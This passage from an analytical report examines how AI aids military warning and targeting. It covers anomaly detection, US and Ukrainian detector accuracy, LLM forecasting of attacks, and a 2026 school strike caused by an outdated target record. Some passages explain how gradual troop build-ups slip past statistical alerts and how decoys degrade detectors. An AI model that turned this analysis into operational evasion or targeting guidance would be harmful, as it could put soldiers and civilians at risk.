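2. An object detector counts the vehicles in each image. Change-detection software can also compare two images directly and mark whatever has appeared or vanished, ignoring shadows and snow as far as it can.
3. The software works out the usual count and how much it varies, allowing for weekends and seasons.
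4. When a new count falls far outside the usual range, the software alerts an analyst, who may order a closer look from another sensor.

The same method works for ships in a port, flatbed wagons at a railway siding or the volume of radio traffic. Suppose the barracks usually holds 200 vehicles, with a standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) of 20, and the alert triggers at 260. If the counts follow a bell curve, ordinary variation will trigger a false alert about once every 740 days. A command that watches 5,000 such sites would still get about seven false alerts a day. That is tolerable if checking each one takes a satellite image and ten minutes of an analyst's time.

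A patient adversary can defeat this method by building up slowly. Suppose the software compares each day's count with the previous 60 days, and the army adds two vehicles a day. The latest count is about 60 above the average, but the steady rise has also widened the standard deviation to about 35. That puts the count 1.7 standard deviations above average, short of the three needed for an alert. The ratio is the same for any steady rate of growth, so the growth alone never triggers an alert, however large the force becomes. Developers can avoid this by comparing every count with a fixed quiet period, but the alert will then trigger every day once the new troops have settled in, and analysts will soon stop reading it.

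Agreement between several sources is good evidence that an army is doing something unusual, but only weak evidence that it is about to attack. Suppose full trains, crowded car parks and unusual radio silence each occur on 1% of days. If they were unrelated, all three would coincide about once in 2,700 years. But a large exercise causes all three, so they will coincide every time the army holds one.

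Language models extend the search to text. They can extract unit names and dates from thousands of reports and compare them with what an agency knows about an adversary's plans. An analyst can also ask a model to estimate the probability of an attack.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The best-known claim that AI gives days of warning comes from a series of US military tests, the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). General Glen VanHerck, who led Northern Command, briefed reporters after the third experiment in July 2021. He gave the example of software that learns how many cars are usually in a car park, flags a change, and prompts someone to take a closer look by satellite. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes him as saying the gain was "not minutes and hours, I'm talking days".

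VanHerck explained that the satellite and radar data already existed, but analysts had sometimes spent days on them before sharing them, or had never looked at them. Software could examine the data within minutes. This is a more modest claim than The War Zone's interpretation, which was that the military might predict the future with some reliability. If a satellite photographs a crowded car park on Monday and an analyst would have opened the image on Thursday, the software saves three days, regardless of when or whether an attack follows.

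The third experiment was not a good test of prediction. According to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), the scenario centred on threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal, and much of the experiment is classified. According to The Watch (2021), only the first of its three stages dealt with indications and warnings, and in the last, real military units responded to simulated threats. Like other exercises, the experiment could test whether an alert reached every headquarters, but not whether the software would recognise a real adversary's preparations.

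VanHerck also said that his command had been using such alerts for more than a year, so it may have useful records. To check his claim, outsiders would need the date of each alert, the date analysts would otherwise have noticed the change, and the number of false alarms, none of which is public. *Defense Command and Control*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), counted twelve of these experiments. Its examples of success are a tenfold rise in the number of targets that Central Command can find and act on in a day, and a quicker way to check whether supplies will support a plan. GAO says other positive examples are classified. Some may concern warning, but they can't support a public claim.

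In Military Online's transcript *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck said that about 98% of the data from the radars watching the northern approaches to North America used to go unanalysed, and that new software now assessed all of it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, he admitted that his command had failed to detect earlier ones. Some of those flights took place before the 2021 experiment, so they are not a clean test of the software, but they do show that a system can process a great deal of data and still miss a kind of object it was not set up to find.

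### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

At the end of October 2021, months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, sent memos to Kyiv that strongly suggested an invasion was coming, according to NDTV. Soon afterwards the CIA's director, William Burns, travelled to Moscow and told Vladimir Putin by telephone that the United States believed he was preparing to invade. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026) recounts that Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship in the Black Sea.

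The public saw part of the same build-up from November 2021, when newspapers began publishing Maxar's commercial satellite images of Russian armour and tents within reach of Ukraine. The images were good evidence that Russia was gaining the ability to invade, but they could not show what Putin would do with it.

Putin himself may not have known whether he would invade. According to senior US officials quoted by The Intercept (2022), he made his final decision only just before the attack, after nearly a year of military build-up. The CIA reported in December, and again in January, that he had not yet committed to invading. Those reports don't contradict the October warning, because Russia could be making serious preparations for an invasion while Putin kept the option of cancelling it.

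The claim that AI predicted the invasion mostly concerns Rhombus Power, a US contractor. Fortune (2024) reports that the company used generative AI to predict the invasion "with 80% certainty four months in advance" for a US government client. Its founder, Anshu Roy, told The National (2023) that his team had processed years of data, down to local business transactions. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite the forecast as a sign of what AI could do, though they call it "reportedly" accurate.

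A forecast made four months before the invasion would date to late October 2021, when the CIA and MI6 sent their memos to Kyiv. Even if the report of the forecast is accurate in every detail, the forecast gave the US government no obvious lead over its own agencies. It could still have been useful as an independent check, or as a warning that Washington could share without exposing a spy.

One correct forecast is also weak evidence of skill. An invasion is only 1.6 times as likely if the true risk is 80% as if it is 50%. To judge the system, a buyer would need all its forecasts, including those for attacks that never happened. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. If the system also put the risk at 80% that April, the October figure is much less impressive.

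A better-documented case of anomaly detection came only hours before the invasion. In the early morning of 24 February 2022, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps near the Russian city of Belgorod, on a road towards the border. Google Maps had only measured slow-moving phones, but the researchers recognised that an army was on the move because they had already seen a radar satellite image of armoured vehicles in the same area.

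The agencies had much more trouble persuading others than finding evidence. When US and British intelligence chiefs presented their assessment to allied officials in the autumn, many were sceptical, according to NDTV. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, denies that Washington had held back anything that "would have made all the difference". The sceptics had reasonable grounds for doubt. The force at the border looked too small to occupy a country the size of Ukraine. They also correctly expected an invasion to be ruinously expensive for Russia, but wrongly assumed that this would deter Putin.

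*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) concludes that the fundamentals of warning have not changed, despite the new interest in open sources. It argues that intelligence gives a significant advantage only if its recipients see its value and use it.

### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israel had more direct evidence but was less successful. The Israeli military published summaries of its inquiries in February 2025, which describe a failure to interpret intelligence more than a failure to collect it. Over several years, military intelligence had obtained Hamas's plans, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, for a mass assault across the border, but had dismissed them as unrealistic. Planners assumed that Hamas could cross at eight points at most, but it had prepared more than 60 routes.

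This reflected a belief that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm to a full-scale war. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had challenged this belief three months before the attack. She had noticed that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the captured plan. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario was imaginary.

Further signs came during the last night, when Hamas fighters switched phones to Israeli SIM cards, which would work on Israeli networks once the fighters had crossed the border. Senior officers discussed the unusual activity before dawn but did not conclude that an attack was imminent. The attack began at about 6:30 a.m. The inquiries also found that Hamas had come close to attacking three times before and had held back. An alarm raised on any of those occasions would have looked false.

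The rule for updating a probability shows why the same sign can alarm one officer and not another:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if an attack is coming / chance of the sign if not).

Suppose one officer puts the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 200. Both learn of a sign that is 50 times as likely before an attack as on other nights. The first should now put the chance at about 0.5% and the second at about 20%. Good software could estimate the factor of 50 more accurately, but the officers would still disagree, because the difference comes entirely from their initial estimates.

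More sensors would have added little. AI might have helped to match the exercise to the plan, since a language model can easily compare long documents with a stream of reports, which people find tedious, but an analyst had already made the match. A model trained on the agency's own files could also have learned the agency's mistake, because the agency had treated the plan as a fantasy in those files.

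### Language models as forecasters

The case for asking a model what an adversary will do has become much stronger since 2025. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a forecaster from the company FutureSearch was asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had assigned parts of the problem to three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7% and listed its reasons.

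Researchers often compare such systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting public events. They use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, its test for AI forecasters, and the best language model it had tested scored 0.101. Those are roughly the scores a forecaster would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively.

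The gap then closed quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a public forecasting platform, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable, which is weaker than proof that they are equal.

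On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether a US state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists others about the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship.

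Telling the Future describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. That caution is somewhat credible because the author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup and would gain from a bolder claim. Even so, the older models that Nemkova tested on conflict escalation are a poor guide to current systems.

### Public questions and secret plans

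Tournament questions mostly concern things with a public record, such as bills, prices and case counts. The best systems gain an advantage by reading more of that record than people can. Preseen's agent, for example, worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But a military plan may be known only to a few officers, who have good reason to mislead anyone reading the news. On 15 February 2022, Russia announced that some of its troops near Ukraine were returning to base and released video of tanks leaving. A forecaster that relied on public reports could reasonably have lowered its estimate of the chance of an invasion, nine days before it began.

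Forecasting an attack also requires someone to ask whether it will happen. Tournament organisers write questions about events that people already consider possible, and a surprise attack may not be among them. AI may help to write the missing questions. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of Mantic, a forecasting company that has worked for the British government, says that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions. A system that generated hundreds of questions about Gaza every night might well have included one on whether Hamas would cross the border in force, but it would still have needed a reason to give that event a high probability.

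As in the VIEWS competition, average scores improve little when a forecaster gives a good warning of a rare event. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 1,000. A forecaster who says 0.1% every day gets a Brier score of about 0.0010. One who correctly narrows the danger to ten days, saying 10% on each of them and zero on the rest, scores 0.0009. The second forecaster is much more useful to a general, but the difference would be hard to see in an average over hundreds of tournament questions.

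Stories of single successes are even less informative. On 25 February 2026, *The Jerusalem Post* asked four chatbots when the United States and Israel would strike Iran. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Grok correctly named 28 February. ChatGPT chose 3 March, Gemini 4 to 6 March, and Claude 7 or 8 March. The four answers covered seven of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, so one of the chatbots was likely to be right if the strikes came in that period.

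Leaders also need answers to conditional questions, such as whether reinforcing a border would make an attack less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think AI still trails the best humans and expect it to improve gradually.

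### Which part of the problem AI improves

AI helps most with finding signs of a threat, and sometimes a warning requires little else. Pierson recalls October 1962, when photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba and gave President Kennedy thirteen days to act. The missiles were a threat whatever Moscow intended to do with them, so finding them early was very valuable. Troops near a border are harder to interpret because they may only be on exercise.

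AI could plausibly help analysts weigh competing explanations for a military buildup, but this is unproven. A language model can set out what an analyst should expect to see next if the troops are training, bluffing or about to attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that generative AI is less prone to human analysts' biases. This is doubtful when the model is given only what those analysts have written, but an agency could test it. Forecasting companies already give their systems only the information available on some past date and check the forecasts against what happened. An intelligence service could similarly give a model its reports from autumn 2021 or September 2023 in the order they arrived, mixed with reports from many periods when an army massed and then went home. The test would be invalid if the model could recall the outcomes from its training, so the service might have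 to disguise the cases. If the model separated the attacks from the false starts better than analysts had at the time, that would be serious evidence that it could help.

AI seems least likely to help with persuading leaders. In 2021 the heads of two intelligence services presented their evidence in person and still failed to convince many allies. A minister who thinks an invasion would be irrational can dismiss a model's 80% estimate as easily as an analyst's warning. A highly accurate track record might eventually change that, but attacks are too rare for any system to build one quickly.

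Governments can partly avoid the need for persuasion by agreeing in advance on modest responses to particular signs. Suppose a signal like the SIM cards appeared on four nights a year. Israel could have woken its border garrisons and launched extra drones each time, without anyone having to believe that an attack was coming. This would have meant four disturbed nights a year and some risk of revealing what Israel had intercepted.

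## How reliably does AI recognise what is on the battlefield?

Object detectors can recognise military vehicles quickly when the view is clear and the scene resembles their training images. They get much worse when the season, the landscape or the enemy's equipment changes. Published accuracy figures for US and Ukrainian systems range from about 10% to 80%, but they measure different things, and most come without a false-alarm rate.

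### How an object detector works

Developers build and test a detector in five steps.

1. People draw a box around every vehicle in a large set of images and give each box a label, such as "launcher" or "lorry". The set also needs images of barns and empty road, so that the model learns what to ignore. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's history of Project Maven.
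2. A neural network guesses boxes and labels for these images. The training software measures how far the guesses are from the human labels, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.
3. Given a new image, the trained network outputs boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It often draws several boxes around one vehicle, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that largely overlap it.
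4. The software shows users only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold.
5. Testers run the detector on labelled images that it did not train on. A detection counts as right if its label is correct and its box overlaps the human one closely enough.

The usual measure of overlap between the detector's box and the correct one is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, and many tests require at least 0.5 for a hit. Suppose a lorry fills a box of 60 by 20 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 900 pixels and cover 1,500, so the ratio is 0.6 and the detection counts as a hit. If the detector's box is also five pixels too low, the ratio falls to 0.39. The test records a false detection and a missed lorry, although an analyst looking at the screen would have found the lorry.

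The overlap rule can therefore make a detector look worse at searching than it is. Precise position matters more for a strike than for a search. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, the US imagery agency, said "you can detect all you want," but without a precise location "you have a problem" (GovCIO Media, *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*).

A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the label is right only if the scores are well calibrated. Developers have to check this, and results from summer images may not apply in winter. Networks can also give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data.

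Poorly labelled training images also limit how well a detector works. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images when they got fed up. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Video was also difficult for the early Maven algorithms because they assessed each frame separately. Manson explains in an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that a detector might recognise a vehicle in one frame and miss it in the next, so the marks on the screen flickered and distracted the operators in Somalia. A solid mark over a person could also hide an object on his shoulder, which an analyst needs to see to tell whether it is a weapon.

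### Choosing the threshold

Suppose 100 enemy vehicles are visible in a day's drone video, and analysts try the same detector at two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 90 | 50 |
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Vehicles missed | 40 | 55 |
| Recall | 60% | 45% |
| Precision | 67% | 90% |

The lower threshold suits a search. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each detection can check all 90 in half an hour and report 60 vehicles. With the higher threshold, the analyst would finish about 13 minutes sooner but miss 15 of those vehicles.

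The higher threshold is better for a strike because a wrong detection may kill someone. But even at that threshold, one detection in ten is wrong, so nobody should fire on the detector's label alone.

A commander who wants more targets may lower the threshold. This adds 40 detections, of which only 15 are right. The precision of the whole list is still 67%, so a commander who looks only at that figure would miss that 25 of the new ones are wrong.

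The example also shows how ambiguous the word "accuracy" is. A spokesman could truthfully describe the detector as 45%, 60%, 67% or 90% accurate, depending on what was measured.

### Maven's published figures

In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Bloomberg reported these figures in 2024, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, repeats them. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other environments.

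These figures compare how often people and software identified objects correctly. They don't include false alarms, and the summary doesn't give the number of images, the kinds of objects or the time the analysts had. Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also thought the comparison was unfair because an algorithm can search far more ground than any analyst and leave people to check what it finds.

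Maven could still help the analysts despite the 24-point gap in their favour. Together they would find about 94% of objects if they miss them for unrelated reasons, but only 84% if the analysts already find everything Maven finds. Software may also find the same object sooner. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven, tested later on the same video, took less than a second. This is a single video, presumably chosen because the result was impressive.

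Older accuracy figures for Project Maven differ, possibly because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80% but a precision of 44%, meaning that 56% of its detections are wrong.

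Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching half a kilometre on each side of the launcher's forty-kilometre road would produce about 400 false detections. Twenty analysts spending 30 seconds on each detection would need ten minutes to clear them all, by which time the launcher might have left.

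### What newer figures measure

More recent official figures mostly measure speed and volume rather than how accurately AI identifies objects. In May 2025, Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes during an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision.

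In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the ways it has helped military commands. It gives no accuracy figure with this claim, which could well hold for large aircraft on a runway in clear weather but not for a launcher under trees.

The 18th Airborne Corps has checked Maven regularly since 2020. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then its deputy commander, said in 2024 that every 90 days, observers watch analysts confirm or correct the software's labels, such as when it identifies an object as a tank. He said the results improved every time, but he gave the Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. The check as he described it would measure how often the software's labels are correct (precision),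 but not what share of the objects actually present it finds (recall).

ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the NGA was also inviting companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. The US government therefore almost certainly has newer accuracy figures. Until it releases them, the 2024 comparison remains the best public one for Maven, although it is too old to describe the current software.

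### Snow, jungle and broken tanks

Distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those encountered in use, probably explains the largest failures in the field. A network learns whatever features distinguish the labelled objects in its training images, including features of the background. In desert video, a vehicle is often a dark shape with a sharp shadow on pale ground. Jungle ground is also dark, and snow hides a vehicle's edges and markings.

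*Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure of 30% or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores at first fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Users therefore couldn't rely on them to assess damage after a strike, and might have fired a second missile at a wreck.

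The Maven team responded by collecting new satellite images, especially of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and having its suppliers retrain the algorithms. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes some of this retraining as happening overnight. The scores recovered, but this took time, and commanders most need a detector to work in the opening days of an invasion. A model trained on tanks queuing on a road might also have been weaker at finding a single tank in a wood, though no public test shows whether it was.

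Preparing recognition algorithms in advance is possible but difficult. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted. Some algorithms have to use video from a boat with a single camera, and a splash of seawater can interrupt the tracking.

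Changing the sensor can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as changing the landscape. A thermal camera records heat, so a warm engine appears bright and painted markings disappear. A radar image shows how surfaces reflect radio waves, so a vehicle may appear as a few bright points. If a detector's training included neither kind of image, only daylight photographs, developers have to collect and label new examples.

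Some obstacles are bureaucratic. Pierson writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt. When the Maven team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

### Recognition in Ukraine's Delta system

Ukraine has an advantage here because its developers train their models on video from the war in which the models will be used. Its main battlefield software, Delta, combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and reports on a shared map. Users watch live feeds in Vezha, the video part of Delta, and software called Avengers searches the feeds for enemy equipment. The training platform, Avengers Labs, draws on five million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*.

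James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the command that assists Ukraine, describes the process in Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator might have thirty feeds on screen when an alert flashes beside one. A person looks at the object and classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown". The record then appears on the map with its position, time, image and source, and nearby units can act on it.

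Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). That is too many for people to watch, so even a mediocre detector is useful.

The ministry's main accuracy claim is 70%, with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds, but accounts differ on what the 70% means.

| Source | What the 70% describes | Closest standard measure |
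|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Share of enemy equipment in the video that the software detects | Recall |
| Digital State | Share of enemy vehicles and equipment that it recognises and classifies | Recall with a correct label |
| Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) | Accuracy for "unique units" | Unclear |
| The Gaze's *Ukraine’s DELTA System Demonstrates Effectiveness with Rapid AI-Driven Target Detection* | Identification accuracy for unique pieces of equipment | Unclear |

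None of these wordings covers false alarms. "Unique" probably means that the ministry counts each vehicle once, however long it stays in view. Suppose a tank is visible for ten seconds, or 250 frames, and the software recognises it in 25 of them. The software would get 10% on a test that scores every frame and 100% on one that counts vehicles. Counting vehicles is sensible, since an operator needs only one alert for each, but it means that Avengers' score of 70 does not show that it is better than Maven, which scored 60.

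The percentage also depends on which equipment is counted in the total. Andreasen's version of the claim refers to equipment visible in the video. If people labelled 100 vehicles in the test video and overlooked another 30 under trees, a detector that found 70 of the 100 and none of the 30 would score 70%, but it would have found only 54% of the vehicles present. In September 2024 the ministry was still working on recognising equipment hidden in forests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12,000 targets*. The Gaze reports that engineers were also still developing detection for night-vision video.

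Outside assessments partly support the ministry's account. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI in Ukraine significantly improves some functions, including drone footage analysis and target recognition, but does not make whole systems autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that AI has not yet revolutionised Russian and Ukrainian drones. Andreasen saw the system in use and wants the US Army to buy it, but he repeats the ministry's 70% figure without offering his own measurement.

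Recognition on board attack drones is less mature. Many drones can lock onto a target that a person has selected and follow it as it moves, which helps when jamming cuts the video link. But Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to steer the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way, and they can see when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. Manson reports that automatic recognition has not been successful on the US drones she investigated.

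Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that will give it access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs data, and a defence source said Britain was considering using the data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The data should help a British detector recognise Russian vehicles in fields and villages like Ukraine's, but it would help less in the Arctic or at sea.

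### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also deliberately change the scene. Camouflage mainly lowers recall because it breaks up or covers the outline the detector learned, while decoys mainly lower precision.

Suppose an enemy has 20 launchers and 60 convincing decoys, and a detector marks 80% of each. Of its 64 detections, 16 are launchers, so its precision is 25%. Its recall is 80%, the same as in a test without decoys. The detector is working as trained, because its developers taught it to mark things that look like launchers, and good decoys do.

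Retraining the model can help if the decoys have a visible flaw, but someone first has to find out which of the labelled objects were decoys. If analysts label decoys as launchers, the next version of the model will learn to make the same mistake.

Adding another kind of sensor often helps AI identify decoys more than using a better model does. A decoy that looks real on camera may not give off an engine's heat or a crew's radio signals. The enemy can imitate those too, but this is more expensive. Watching for longer also helps because real units eventually move, resupply or fire, but a commander may not have time to wait.

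### When sources agree

Data fusion can correct a detector's mistake or make it more convincing. Suppose one in ten long vehicles on the wooded road is a launcher, and the detector is eight times as likely to label a vehicle "launcher" if it is one than if it is another long vehicle. One "launcher" label then raises the chance that the vehicle is a launcher from 10% to 47%, by the rule for updating odds in the previous section.

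If a radar whose errors are independent of the camera's also indicates a launcher, and its evidence is equally strong, the chance that a launcher is present rises to 88%. If the radar instead gives equally strong evidence against a launcher, it cancels out the camera's evidence and the chance falls back to 10%.

Now suppose there is no radar. A drone crew reports the detection, a headquarters includes it in a summary, and an allied agency repeats the summary. Software that treats these as three independent sources would put the chance at 98%, but all three come from one video, so the correct figure is still 47%. A person can make this error too, but might recognise the wording. The software needs a record of where each item came from.

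Two detectors that use separate cameras may still mistake the same lorry for a launcher if they were trained on the same images. If British and Ukrainian models are both trained on Avengers Labs data, their agreement will be weaker evidence than agreement between models with different training.

AI can also make mistakes when matching sightings to vehicles. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in a minute, so two sightings 600 metres and one minute apart could be of the same lorry or of two different ones. A wrong match makes the vehicle count too low or too high.

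Delta reduces these risks by attaching observations to one object and keeping the source, image and history, so users can check the evidence and contact the crew that reported it. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) describe a case in which scattered sightings that meant little on their own together revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. They also saw a howitzer's record, which showed when it was first sighted and how often units had attacked it. This information helps the next unit avoid wasting a drone on a wreck.

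Later users inherit any early mistake in the record. If the first crew labels a tractor as a howitzer, the next crew may see the label before it sees the video. Andreasen wants exercises to include decoys, duplicate reports, old positions and conflicting classifications. It would also be useful to plant one wrong label and count how many units repeat it.

### An object, its side and its purpose

AI may label an object correctly but leave out what a commander most needs to know, such as who is inside a vehicle. During the 2019 US raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle, which would have counted as a success in a test of object recognition. A ground commander called in an attack, which killed two people in the vehicle and cost their friend, a farm worker, his right arm, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded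 a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. The US military rejected the worker's claim of harm.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also examines early use of Maven in Somalia and finds no evidence that it made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. US strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven was introduced, but policy changes contributed, so the figures don't establish that Maven caused the deaths. The figures still weaken the claim that better detection alone saves civilians.

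Telling the two sides apart is difficult even for software designed to do it. Méheut and Konovalova report that Delta's screens mark Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and cases where friend and foe are hard to distinguish in orange. Both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a vehicle's type often isn't enough to identify its side. Location helps until one side breaks through the front line. The orange frame is useful because the operator can see when to look for other evidence.

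Each further judgment adds a chance of error. If a detector is right that an object is an armoured vehicle 90% of the time, right about the type in 80% of those cases, and right about the side in 85% of the cases where the first two are correct, it gets all three right only 61% of the time. When a screen shows a single confidence score, the user can't tell from it which of these judgments the score covers.

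Armed forces sometimes assume what a target is instead of identifying it. Manson says some US planners would accept weaker algorithms in a war in the western Pacific because they expect that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared area and that anything still there would be hostile. A detector would then only have to find ships. If five fishing boats stayed behind, even a perfect ship detector would mark all five as targets.

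Models that combine language and images may help analysts work out what a site is used for. Whitworth wants NGA staff to be able to ask such a model about a place and get an answer based on both text and pictures. The model might describe lorries beside a warehouse as a supply depot, but that answer could reflect what usually appears beside warehouses in its training data as much as what is in the image. An analyst should therefore ask the model to mark every lorry it counted, and look for evidence that would distinguish a depot from a food market.

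Intent is even harder to recognise. The Maven algorithm that spotted a person in the bushes during a raid could show that someone was there, but not whether he was waiting to shoot or hiding from the gunfire. Even a building's current use may not be visible from above. A detector can count the vehicles outside, but the building's recorded function comes from a database entry that may be years out of date.

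## What happens when the stored intelligence is wrong?

A missile can hit the building its planners chose and still kill the wrong people if they relied on an outdated record. Planners choose fixed targets, such as barracks and depots, from a target database, which is the official record of each site's function and location. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the US database still listed a primary school in the southern town of Minab as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. US Tomahawk missiles destroyed the school that morning.

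### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to the IRGC naval base next door. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a republished Bloomberg investigation and the fullest account of the strike, reports that builders had apparently finished the walls by 2017 and that a 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, points out that the school had also been online for years.

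One US analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst had noted modifications to the site. A US official quoted in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* said the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who prepared the targets did not know it was one. A note about a new wall would have been a reason to check the site again, but identifying the building as a school should have taken it off any target list.

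Planners had little time to discover the mistake. Officials in the Los Angeles Times article said that the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, with more than 1,000 targets on the first day, left less time to finalise the targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but the Maven Smart System did much of that work in several minutes. IRGC naval sites were a priority. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the same classification would not have exposed the mistake.

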